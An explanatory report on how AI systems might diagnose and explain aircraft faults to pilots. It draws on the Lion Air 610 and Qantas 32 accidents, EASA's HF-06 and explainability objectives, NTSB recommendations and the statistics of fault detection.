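# Explaining faults to pilots: AI diagnosis and explainability in abnormal aircraft operations

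## How pilots find out what has failed

An abnormal operation is a phase of flight in which a failure or an outside disturbance requires action beyond the normal procedures, and an emergency is a severe case of this. Airliners monitor their own systems and alert the pilots when a measurement goes out of bounds, but the pilots still do most of the work of figuring out what has broken, why, and how it affects the rest of the flight. Engineers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help with this work, and European regulators have published guidance on what such a system should explain to the pilot. The system would work alongside pilots who already have fixed roles, a fixed order of tasks and, for most faults, a written procedure.

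### Who does what

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they can swap in flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the loss of Lion Air flight 610, reproduces US guidance that the pilot flying should stay engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring is mainly responsible for reading checklists and working on the fault.

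Pilots learn to "fly, navigate, communicate", which means keeping control of the aircraft first, then knowing where it is going, then talking to anyone else. Boeing's training manual, quoted by KNKT, fits fault handling into that order. Whoever notices the malfunction calls it out, the pilot flying keeps flying, and the crew analyses the situation. The pilot monitoring starts a checklist only after the crew has positively identified the malfunctioning system. So the crew has to do at least some diagnosis before it reaches the checklist, where it has the most written help.

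Boeing also says crews should consider troubleshooting beyond the published steps only if completing the checklist leaves them in an unacceptable situation, because improvised steps can disable more of the aircraft. But Boeing acknowledges in the same handbook that checklists cannot cover every conceivable situation, and that crews may have to combine parts of more than one checklist after several failures.

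### Alerts and checklists

An alert is a visual, aural or tactile signal that a monitored condition has occurred. The US Federal Aviation Administration's certification rule on alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires them to give the crew the information it needs to identify the abnormal condition and determine the right action, if there is one. Alerts must also stay intelligible when several occur together. The rule ranks them by urgency, and the US Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) describes the ranks. A warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory for awareness and possibly a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses (US Department of Transportation, 2013). An alert can arguably meet all these requirements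 by identifying a condition, such as two airspeeds that disagree, without identifying its cause.

Most large airliners show their alerts in one place. Airbus calls its system ECAM, for electronic centralised aircraft monitoring, and the equivalent on most Boeing jets is EICAS, the engine-indicating and crew-alerting system. ECAM displays the matching procedure with the alert, and the pilots work through it line by line. The Boeing 737 has neither. Its pilots get a master caution light, panel lamps and short messages on the flight displays, and they look up the procedure in a handbook.

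For a few faults, the first steps are too urgent to look up. Pilots memorize these steps, called memory items, and do them before opening the checklist. The 737's Airspeed Unreliable checklist begins with four, whose main purpose is to set a known pitch angle and engine thrust. According to the training manual that KNKT quotes, those settings keep the aircraft clear of both stall and overspeed at any weight and altitude. A crew can therefore apply them before working out which instrument is wrong.

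Alerting systems already do a little diagnostic work, mostly by withholding alerts. Designers build in delays to screen out passing disturbances. For example, the 737's message about disagreeing airspeeds appears only when the two pilots' readings have differed by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds. Designers also inhibit, or suppress, alerts when they would mislead or distract pilots. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the A380's ECAM divides a flight into 12 phases and holds back many messages during phases such as takeoff and the initial climb.

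Alerting systems then rank the remaining messages by urgency. ECAM shows the most important procedure first, and a more important message will interrupt a less important one. This ranking involves no causal reasoning, so the most urgent message may be an effect whose cause is further down the list or missing from it. On the A320 family, Airbus also marks some failures as secondary, meaning that another failure caused them. This does rely on causal reasoning, but engineers did it in advance and only for the combinations of failures they foresaw.

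### Lion Air 610: one vane, several alerts

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the airflow. Each vane supplies two computers. One drives the stall warning on that side, and the other uses the angle in calculating that side's airspeed and altitude and passes the angle to the flight controls. A bad vane can therefore set off alerts that seem unrelated to it, as KNKT found on Lion Air 610.

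| Symptom | Condition behind it | Link to the left vane |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker (the captain's control column vibrates) | Wing apparently close to a stall | The stall-warning computer uses the vane's angle |
| IAS DISAGREE message | Airspeeds more than 5 knots apart for over 5 seconds | The angle enters the captain's airspeed calculation |
| ALT DISAGREE message | Altitudes more than 200 feet apart for over 5 seconds | The angle enters the captain's altitude calculation |
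| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | A system that changes column forces at high angles of attack runs for over 30 seconds | A false high angle keeps it running |
| Repeated nose-down trim | High angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up | The flight control computer uses the vane's angle |

Every alert in the table was correct, in that the condition it reported had occurred. A diagnosis states which fault, or which ranked set of possible faults, best explains the symptoms. "The left vane reads 21 degrees too high" explains all five rows. For a crew in flight, the root cause is the fault described in only as much detail as affects what they should do. This diagnosis gives about as much detail as the crew needs, since knowing the vane's repair history would not change their actions.

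Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The day before, an engineer had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement had a 21-degree bias that the installation test missed. According to KNKT, the flight recorder shows that the left and right sensor readings differed by 21 degrees during the takeoff roll, but nothing on the flight deck displayed the difference. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The first officer called out an airspeed disagreement nine seconds later and an altitude disagreement 28 seconds after that.

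The captain, who was flying, asked for the Airspeed Unreliable memory items about a minute after liftoff, but the first officer did not do them. The first officer began reading the checklist three minutes and 40 seconds later. By then the flaps were coming up for the last time. With the flaps up, the false angle-of-attack reading repeatedly activated MCAS, a function that trims the nose down at high angles of attack and that appeared in neither the crew's manuals nor their training. The crew trimmed the nose back up about twenty times. The captain then handed over control without describing the problem, and the first officer did not trim back enough. The aircraft hit the sea about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing everyone aboard.

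The crew looked for evidence about which instruments to believe. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, but a controller's screen shows the altitude that the aircraft itself transmits, so the answer could not show which altimeter was right. The checklist also included a test in which pilots stabilise the aircraft, compare each airspeed with a table, and distrust any that is more than 20 knots out. The aircraft was never stable enough for this. KNKT adds that the two pilots' airspeed readings were only about 15 knots apart, so the test might have missed the faulty side anyway. The best clue was that the stick shaker signalled an imminent stall even though the aircraft was flying fast and roughly level.

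The AOA DISAGREE message would have come close to naming the fault. It should appear when the two vanes differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About a fifth of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air had not. Boeing considered the message supplementary, and its checklist for the message contained no action for the crew. KNKT found that the message's absence deprived the crew of valid information and reduced their understanding of the situation. Boeing's view has some merit, because the message would not have identified the faulty vane or pointed to MCAS, and it might not have prevented the crash by itself.

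It is easier to see how an AOA DISAGREE alert would have helped on the ground. The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same symptoms, and that crew regained control by switching off the electric trim. Afterwards the captain logged the airspeed, altitude and column-force alerts but left out the stick shaker, thinking the airspeed problem had caused it, when both were symptoms of the faulty angle-of-attack reading. The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log, flushed the pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft, which flew the next morning with the fault still present. KNKT points out that the troubleshooting procedure for AOA DISAGREE includes a check of the angle the vane reports, but the procedures for the airspeed and altitude messages do not. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also with a faulty angle-of-attack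 reading, US accident investigators recommended standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer to pilots.

### Qantas 32: one burst, fifty minutes of procedures

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had less trouble seeing where the failure had started. On 4 November 2010, four minutes out of Singapore, they heard two bangs, and ECAM showed an overheating turbine in the second of their A380's four engines. A turbine disc had burst. Its fragments went through the left wing and the belly, damaging about 650 wires, and messages about other systems followed. The crew later recalled 17 groups of messages, several containing more than one, about hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel. The ATSB says the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. Its reconstruction from recorded data shows the message list cleared after about 36 minutes, so the longer figure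 probably includes the crew's review of what still worked.

The crew had time to question the messages because the aircraft was controllable, had plenty of fuel and had five pilots on the flight deck for a training check. They flew a holding pattern near the airport and worked through the messages in ECAM's order, without assuming they were correct. When a warning came up for the yellow hydraulic system, which is powered by the two engines on the undamaged side, they suspected that ECAM had failed. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over and decided that an ECAM malfunction was unlikely. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched a real condition. However, the crew declined to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact.

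ECAM could rank these messages, but it could not combine them into a diagnosis of severed wiring and a holed wing. The pilots worked that out themselves, partly by sending the second officer into the cabin, who saw fuel trailing from the wing. The crew told the ATSB that they had begun to understand how the failure affected the aircraft by the time they completed all the required actions. The recorded data show that this was no more than 72 minutes after the first message. They still had to work out whether they could stop on the runway. Their first calculation, with nine failed systems entered, gave no result. A second, using the aircraft's actual weight, showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, with no injuries reported.

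For most of that time, this crew didn't understand the consequences, whereas the Lion Air crew didn't know the cause. Both kinds of knowledge are part of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An alert on its own mainly helps pilots grasp what is happening.

### Learned models and their explanations

Engineers can add more rules like those that mark a failure as secondary, but someone has to foresee each combination. Another approach is machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples, such as sensor recordings from flights with known faults. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers. The resulting model can detect patterns that nobody thought to write down and that span dozens of signals.

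A drawback of learned models is that their diagnoses can be hard to explain. The condition for IAS DISAGREE fits in one sentence. A neural network, a common type of learned model, may pass its inputs through millions of multiplications and additions, and usually no single number in it stands for "left vane" or "blocked tube". Inspecting all the numbers would still not show why the model picked one fault over another.

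An explanation of a model's output is an account of why the model produced it, and is easily confused with an account of the fault. For example, "The left vane is reading too high" explains the alerts, while "The model chose the vane because the right vane, the pitch and the engine thrust all fit normal flight" explains the diagnosis. A pilot may need the second explanation to judge whether to believe the first. The second can also be wrong, because a fluent list of reasons may accompany a diagnosis that the model reached in some other way. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually determined the output.

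An imaginary twin-engined airliner is wired like the 737 MAX and carries an AI system that receives the readings of both angle-of-attack vanes along with the other flight data. Just after takeoff, the left vane starts to read too high. The captain's stick shaker activates, and the airspeeds on the two sides disagree, then the altitudes, while the first officer's instruments look normal. A blocked airspeed probe on the captain's side would explain the airspeed disagreement but not the difference between the vanes. A failed air data computer could upset both airspeed and altitude, but a different computer drives the stick shaker. A real stall should show on both vanes. Together these observations point to the left vane, though how much weight each one deserves is a question of probability. The crew would then need to know that they should fly by the first officer's instruments, and which automatic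 functions are still using the bad signal.

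## What the rules ask an AI system to tell the pilot

No aviation rule yet requires an AI system to explain a fault to a pilot. The closest thing is a sentence of guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval for AI in aviation. Under HF-06, a human-factors objective for complex situations in abnormal operations, a company should design its AI system to identify the problem and share with the user a diagnosis, the root cause, a strategy for resolving it, and the expected operational consequences. Under a corollary, the system should also be able to "process and act upon arguments shared by the end user", who on a flight deck is the pilot.

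On the imaginary airliner with the faulty left vane, a full answer might be as follows. The captain's airspeed and altitude are unreliable, most likely because the left angle-of-attack vane reads too high. The crew should fly by the first officer's instruments. The stick shaker will probably continue. For the rest of the flight, the crew should not trust any automatic function that uses the left vane.

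EASA follows most objectives with an "anticipated means of compliance", a provisional account of how a company could show that it has met the objective. The compliance text for HF-06 is more than a page long and does not quite match the objective itself.

### Levels of AI, and where HF-06 applies

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the pilot makes the decisions and carries out all the actions. A Level 1A system adds to what the pilot can perceive, for example by pointing out nearby traffic. A Level 1B system helps the pilot choose, for example by suggesting where to divert. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but the pilot oversees them all and can override any of them. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely at Level 3A and nobody monitoring it at Level 3B.

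EASA also divides Level 2 into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). A Level 2A system does tasks that its designers assigned to it in advance, such as configuring the aircraft for landing, and reports back. A Level 2B system and the pilot share their assessments of the situation, exchange arguments about what to do, and can change the strategy or the division of tasks as they go.

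HF-06 belongs to Level 2B. EASA says it wrote its teaming objectives for collaborating systems, and it lists identifying and diagnosing abnormal situations among the abilities collaboration requires. A Level 2A system could announce a fault and continue its assigned task. The corollary about arguments makes sense only if the pilot can dispute the diagnosis and get a useful response.

A company could therefore build a diagnostic aid to which HF-06 does not apply. An aid that only displayed a likely fault and left every decision and action to the crew would look more like Level 1B. In September 2026, AVweb reported on a product of roughly this kind, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Such a system would still need to give the pilot explanations, because EASA sees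 a need for them from Level 1B upwards.

### The demands one by one

EASA's idea of a complex situation starts with the pilot's workload. A busy, stressed pilot can fixate on one solution and stop considering others. EASA defines an abnormal situation broadly, including system failures, extreme weather, interference, the loss of an outside input, unexpected airspace closures and strikes. It wrote the paper for air traffic control as well as flight decks, which explains some of the items on that list.

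To *identify the problem*, the system should work out which of its own functions is compromised. EASA distinguishes three conditions: the system is not functioning, it is functioning but its output is inappropriate, or it could function but the information it relies on is unreliable. The third would apply to an AI system that receives readings from a faulty vane.

To *share the diagnosis*, the system should tell the user what is wrong, by whatever means suits the situation and at a level likely to lead to action. EASA also wants the system to record the diagnosis and pass it to technical staff. That could have mattered on the evening before the Lion Air accident, when the engineer in Jakarta had to work from a log with no record of the stick shaker.

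EASA explains *root cause* with an example from air traffic control. An AI system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice should be able to detect that a transmitter has failed and its messages are not going out. More generally, it should check whether the services it depends on are working and, if not, find the source of the problem. The transmitter is outside the AI system, so EASA expects the search for a cause to extend beyond the system's own software.

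The *resolution strategy* may be to stop using the AI system, suspend the current division of tasks, or restart a service with an emergency checklist. EASA concedes that designers may not be able to define every scenario and outcome, and insists only that the system tell the user its strategy. EASA does not explain what should happen if that strategy departs from the manufacturer's procedure. This is a serious gap for a flight deck, where Boeing treats improvised steps as a last resort.

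The *anticipated consequences* follow from the same examples. If the crew switches the AI system off, they lose the information it supplied and have to work in what EASA calls a degraded mode. They will know about only some of the effects, so the system should point them out. EASA is referring here to the consequences of the remedy, but the Qantas 32 crew also needed to know the consequences of the fault itself, above all whether the damaged aircraft could stop on the runway.

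EASA gives no separate compliance text for the corollary, but neighbouring objectives help clarify it. The system should be able to change its picture of the situation when the user asks (HF-03) and handle the rejection of a proposal (HF-05, which covers complex situations in normal operations). It should also offer alternatives and support its positions (HF-08).

None of these objectives specifies how far the system should give way to the pilot. Suppose the first officer on the imaginary airliner points out that the right-hand airspeed matches the speed expected for the current pitch and thrust. This new evidence should strengthen the diagnosis of a fault on the left side. If the captain says that it feels like a blocked airspeed probe, the system should probably keep the vane at the top of its list and mention that a blocked probe would not make the two vanes disagree. A system that dropped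 its diagnosis whenever a pilot objected would be of little use, even though it would satisfy the words "act upon".

### Does the system diagnose the aircraft or itself?

HF-06 on its own seems to mean that the AI system should help the pilot understand what has gone wrong with the aircraft in flight. But with its compliance text, it seems to be mostly about faults in the AI system itself, which should notice that it has stopped working properly, tell the pilot, and explain what the pilot will have to do without. A company could design very different products depending on which reading it followed.

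There is a good deal of support for the aircraft reading:

- EASA's definition of an abnormal situation consists mainly of events outside the AI system, such as storms and airspace closures.
- HF-05, the matching objective for normal operations, is plainly about the flight and not the AI system's health. It has the system look for a better strategy than the pilot's, judged by things like time, workload and distance flown.
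- EASA says that it had a "holistic support system" in mind for this group of objectives.
- The paper has a separate section on failure management, so an objective purely about the AI system's own failures would partly duplicate it.

The case for the self-diagnosis reading rests on EASA's text on compliance, which refers to "its functions" and gives withdrawing the AI system or suspending its tasks as the main examples of a remedy. EASA also limits diagnosis to the allocation pattern, the division of tasks between human and AI system at that moment, because it does not want an all-encompassing system, which it associates with Level 3B.

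The two readings lead to much the same diagnosis of the faulty vane. The vane supplies the AI system with data, so a system that checks its own inputs has to detect that the left vane is wrong. The readings differ more over what the system must tell the pilot about the consequences. A self-diagnosing system could report only that its speed advice is no longer reliable, whereas a system that diagnoses the aircraft would have to add which instruments to use and which automatic functions still depend on the vane. On Qantas 32, the diagnoses would also have differed. A self-diagnosing system might have correctly reported that it had lost its data from the left wing and left the crew to work out that a turbine disc had burst.

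To diagnose itself, a system needs tests of its own functions, plausibility checks on its inputs, and a map of the services it depends on. To diagnose the aircraft, it also needs data from the engines, hydraulics, electrics, fuel and flight controls, a representation of how a fault in one spreads to the others, and a way to calculate things like landing distance.

The more ambitious design is also subject to a limit on safety-critical uses. Aviation engineers assign software a development assurance level, with A for the most critical functions. EASA says it will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B, and for models trained on unlabelled data it will start at the much less critical level D. If a wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to shut down a healthy engine, the component producing it might well fall under the ban, unless the designers put an independent check between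 the diagnosis and the crew's action.

The one relevant example in EASA's annex is Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot for large airliners with a single pilot. EASA's advisers invented it because EASA found no compelling Level 2B product to use as an illustration, or any Level 2 product beyond the research stage. Proxima can talk with the pilot, enter data in the flight management computer, handle the radio and lower the landing gear. It also monitors the pilot for signs of overload or incapacitation, and the proposed inputs include eye movements, grip strength and sweat. Most relevantly, EASA lists the "identification and management of failure" among the tasks Proxima can take charge of.

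In the accompanying scenario, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt on a flight from Paris when its automatic flight control system fails. The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and, depending on what it detects, may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the controller. The failure is in the aircraft, not in Proxima, which supports the aircraft reading. But EASA does not describe what Proxima would say about the cause of the failure, so the example doesn't show what a good diagnosis would look like. The scenario is also a rough draft. It has Proxima monitoring "the still functioning" autopilot after the autopilot has been lost.

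Proxima suggests a way to reconcile the objective with its compliance text. If the allocation pattern puts the AI system in charge of managing failures, aircraft faults are within its remit, and the limit in the compliance text no longer excludes them. If the pattern gives it only the radio, it has to diagnose only radio problems. The best interpretation of HF-06 is probably that the system should diagnose faults in itself, in the services it relies on, and in whatever parts of the aircraft its designers have assigned to it. A company would be wise to name those parts early and agree them with EASA, because the amount of evidence it needs depends heavily on them.

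EASA does not set out specific tests for HF-06, so the evidence in the following table is inferred from the wording of the objective and its compliance text.

| Demand | Evidence for a system that diagnoses the aircraft | Evidence for a system that diagnoses itself and its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem | Missed and false detections across recorded and simulated faults, including combinations | Tests that disable a function, corrupt an output and feed in bad data |
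| Share the diagnosis | Simulator trials in which busy pilots understand the message and act correctly; a record that engineers can use | Trials in which pilots notice that the system has degraded and stop relying on it; the same kind of record |
| Find the root cause | Cases with known causes, including different faults with similar symptoms | Failures introduced into each service the system depends on |
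| Give a resolution strategy | Comparison with published procedures, and with expert crews' judgement where no procedure exists | Demonstrations that the system can withdraw and return its tasks to the pilot safely |
| State the consequences | Predicted lost functions, range and landing distance, compared with performance data | A complete account of the information and tasks that the pilot loses |
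| Act on the pilot's arguments | Trials with both sound and mistaken objections to the diagnosis | Trials in which a pilot reports a bad input that the system has missed, or wrongly doubts a good one |

### Explaining how the system reached its diagnosis

Under HF-06, the system should give the pilot an account of the fault. Pilots may also need reasons to believe that account. EASA covers these in ten further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, on operational explainability, which is a system's ability to give its user understandable, relevant and timely reasons for its outputs during operation. EASA deals separately with explanations for engineers and accident investigators, who need far more detail about a model's inner workings.

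| Subject | What the company should do | Applied to the vane diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Need (EXP-10) | Work out the need for an explanation of each output that matters to a task | The crew has to decide which instruments to trust, so the diagnosis needs reasons |
| Clarity (EXP-11) | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Left vane reads too high", and not "air data anomaly" |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate | The right vane, pitch and thrust all fit normal flight |
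| Level of detail (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Match the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust; let users adjust it where the system allows | One line during the climb, with more available later |
| Timing (EXP-15, EXP-16) | Define when explanations appear, and give more on request | The action first, with the evidence when the crew asks for it |
| Validity (EXP-17) | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The reasons shown are the ones that determined the diagnosis |
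| Monitoring (EXP-18, EXP-19) | Train users to handle warnings about operating limits and low confidence; report unsafe operating conditions in time | A warning that the system was not designed for this combination of faults |

EASA suggests that a relevant explanation could include the goal of an action, the steps of the reasoning, the weight of each factor, the trade-offs and the sources of the data. The sources seem especially useful for the vane, because a pilot who learns that the diagnosis rests partly on the right-hand instruments can check whether those instruments look sensible. EASA also suggests information about the assumptions and context behind the model's training. A crew could hardly use this during a climb with the stick shaker going, so it makes more sense as preparation. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what pilots learn about a system in training and use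 later to interpret its behaviour.

EASA's timing guidance seems to conflict with HF-06, because it says that a user in a time-critical situation will get no benefit from a real-time explanation. The two are compatible if the pilot gets the diagnosis and the action to take immediately and the supporting reasons later, though designers still have to decide how much to tell a pilot who is under pressure.

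The validity objective, EXP-17, is the least developed of the ten. EASA gives it one sentence and no means of compliance, compared with several paragraphs on relevance and on levels of detail. EXP-17 would be a natural place to require explanations to be faithful to the model's reasons, since a persuasive explanation that misreports them could make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject. But EASA does not define validity there, and a company could take it to mean only that the stated reasons are true of the aircraft. For example, an explanation could correctly state that the right vane's reading fits normal flight, even if that reading had not influenced the model. Checking whether a stated reason did influence the model requires tests of the explanation method itself.

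### What flight-deck rules already require

EASA treats an existing rule on flight-deck design, CS 25.1302, as a sufficient first framework for Level 1 AI and as a base for the Level 2 objectives. *CS* stands for certification specification, and the US has a rule with the same number. The review *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) traces the rule to an FAA study that began in 1999 and found 35 human-factors problems in the certification requirements of the time. Those requirements covered each flight-deck system separately, while the new rule covers all the equipment that pilots use for their tasks as a whole and requires its design to match what pilots can do. EASA adopted the rule in 2007 and the FAA in 2013.

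Most of 25.1302 is meant to prevent pilot error by making equipment easier to use, and its last part is meant to help crews manage the errors they still make. The accompanying guidance covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and error management. EASA notes that it developed this guidance with industry for conventional automation. The alerting rule, 25.1322, is closer to diagnosis, but it only requires alerts to identify the abnormal condition, not its cause. A flight deck could therefore satisfy both rules and still leave the crew to find the bad vane.

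US accident investigators wanted to close that gap before EASA wrote HF-06. On 26 September 2019, after the two 737 MAX accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a report on the assumptions behind safety assessments and the effects of multiple alerts on pilots. The NTSB was concerned that the accident crews had not responded to MCAS as Boeing, following FAA guidance, had assumed when it assessed the hazard. Two of the report's seven recommendations to the FAA concern diagnosis. In A-19-15, the NTSB asks the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better, and in A-19-16 it asks the FAA to require such tools on transport aircraft once the standards exist (NTSB).

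The NTSB's recommendation A-19-15 covers both "direct and indirect" indications. On the imaginary airliner, a message that the two vanes disagree would be a fairly direct indication of the fault, and a message that the airspeeds disagree would be indirect. A tool that connected the two messages would do much of what HF-06 describes, and it would not need to be an AI system. The NTSB recommends a result without specifying the technology, while EASA starts with an AI system and asks what it should be able to do. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding by themselves, because the agency investigates accidents and cannot make rules.

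The two regulators also describe AI differently. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance lists avoiding personification among its principles. EASA shares this concern to some extent, and refers to a machine's "situation representation" to avoid implying that the machine is aware. But EASA also predicts that AI systems will soon become teammates, and HF-06 depends on that idea because it requires the pilot and the system to exchange arguments.

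### How binding the guidance is

The concept paper is meant to give companies an early view of what EASA may expect. EASA says it is not definitive guidance and does not guarantee approval. It can still matter in a real project because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document setting out the agency's position on a particular point during certification.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and means of compliance. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (EASA). The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, as EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament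 approved a delay to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in safety components covered by EU product laws, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026).

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, so it includes the kind of system EASA wrote HF-06 for. The proposal is generic, but EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come.

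EASA is revising the concept paper at the same time. It published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules (EASA (2026)). Symbolic AI is relevant to diagnosis because engineers can write known links between faults and symptoms as rules. EASA's announcements of the NPA and Proposed Issue 3 describe broad topics rather than individual objectives, so they do not confirm that either text keeps HF-06. Human factors remain a main subject of the NPA, but EASA has been rearranging its objectives. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows overreliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors.

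There may be time to clear up the ambiguity before anyone has to comply with the rules. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 system to win approval before 2035. EASA told Halldale that the current proposal also rules out safety-related systems that keep learning in service. A diagnostic model would therefore have to be trained before installation, and its makers could correct it only through controlled updates, even if it had failed to recognise a fault in flight.

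## Detecting a fault and finding its root cause

Before an AI system can explain a fault to a pilot, it has to detect that something is wrong and diagnose which fault is responsible. Both are harder in flight than in a hangar. Schutte, Abbott and colleagues (1987) point out in *An evaluation of a real-time fault diagnosis expert system for aircraft applications* that a fault can spread while the aircraft keeps flying, that the crew's own corrections can change the symptoms, and that the information is incomplete. A mechanic can take more measurements or swap a part to see what happens, but a crew mostly has to rely on the sensors on board.

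### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest detector compares a reading with a fixed limit, like the one behind the 737's IAS DISAGREE message. It is easy to see why such an alert appeared. But a limit on a single reading has to allow for the full range of values in normal flight, so it can be slow to catch a fault. For example, an engine could run much too hot for its current thrust and still be below its maximum temperature.

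A detector can catch a fault sooner if it calculates what a reading should be at that moment. NASA's Langley Research Center took this approach in the 1980s in Faultfinder, a research programme on AI that diagnoses faults on the flight deck. *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation* (Abbott, 1991) describes a monitor that compared engine readings with a numerical simulation of a healthy engine. The monitor flagged a reading as soon as it differed from the expected value, even if it was still within the normal range. The drawback is that engineers have to build an accurate simulation, because its errors look like engine faults.

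A learned anomaly detector learns how the readings usually vary together from recordings of normal flights, so it needs no equations. It then scores how unusual each new set of readings is. It can react to faults that nobody foresaw, but the score alone does not identify what is wrong. A healthy aircraft could also get a high score, for example on a steep approach to an airport that was missing from the training data.

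Each kind of detector has to cope with noisy sensors. NASA's Ames Research Center has a testbed called ADAPT, an electrical power system with batteries, relays and circuit breakers like those on an aircraft or spacecraft, into which engineers can inject faults. *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) compared ten diagnostic programs on it. Nine of them ran on a reduced version with a single battery. In one fault-free run, a current sensor spiked briefly, and seven of the nine programs reported a fault. In another run, a voltage sensor froze at a value inside its normal range, and only one program reported it. The sign of the fault was that the reading had stopped fluctuating, which a fixed limit cannot detect.

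Designers can avoid some false alarms by making the detector wait, but this slows detection and sometimes causes missed faults. Two modellers in the ADAPT tests used the same diagnostic engine, HyDE. The version that waited for the readings to settle raised no false alarms, but it took 13 seconds on average to detect a fault and missed 47% of faults. The other version took about 0.1 seconds and missed 7%, but had a false-positive rate of 20%. The two versions also represented the sensor readings differently, so the waiting may not explain all of the difference in results.

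### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault occurs once per 100,000 flight hours, and a detector catches 99% of these faults but raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours. (These figures are invented.) Over a million flight hours, there will be on average ten faults, 9.9 of them detected, and 100 false alarms. Only 9.9 of the 109.9 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

The fault is so rare that even a good detector's occasional false alarms outnumber the real ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would leave the share of real alarms at about 9%. Cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 hours would raise that share to 50%, and one per million hours would raise it to 91%. An aircraft with a hundred detectors, each for a different fault and each with the original false alarm rate, would give its crews a false alarm every 100 hours.

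A second check can help if it fails for different reasons than the detector. If the check passes 95% of the real alarms and only 10% of the false ones, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to about 48%. If the same noise causes errors in both, the check adds little.

The false-alarm rates from ADAPT are very weak evidence of whether a detector is good enough for an airliner. The reduced system had 30 fault-free runs of about four minutes each, so a program that raised no false alarms in them had run for only about two hours of normal operation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, engineers would need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm. Kurtoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would consist mostly of long periods without faults.

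### Telling a bad sensor from a bad aircraft

An odd reading may mean that the aircraft has a problem or that the sensor does. The usual way to tell is redundancy, or having more than one source for the same quantity. If two sensors disagree, one is probably wrong, but the system can't tell which. With three, it can vote, rejecting a sensor that disagrees with the other two. Voting fails if the same cause affects two of the three. For example, if ice freezes two vanes in the same position, the system will reject the good one.

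The extra source can be a calculation from other measurements instead of another sensor of the same kind. In steady, wings-level flight with little vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the climb angle. If the imaginary airliner has its nose 15 degrees up and is climbing at 8 degrees, its angle of attack should be about 7 degrees. If the right vane reads 7 and the left reads 28, the calculation supports the right vane. In a real stall, the calculation would normally give a high angle too. The system would need to get the climb angle from the first officer's altitude or a separate motion sensor, because the left vane has also corrupted the captain's altitude.

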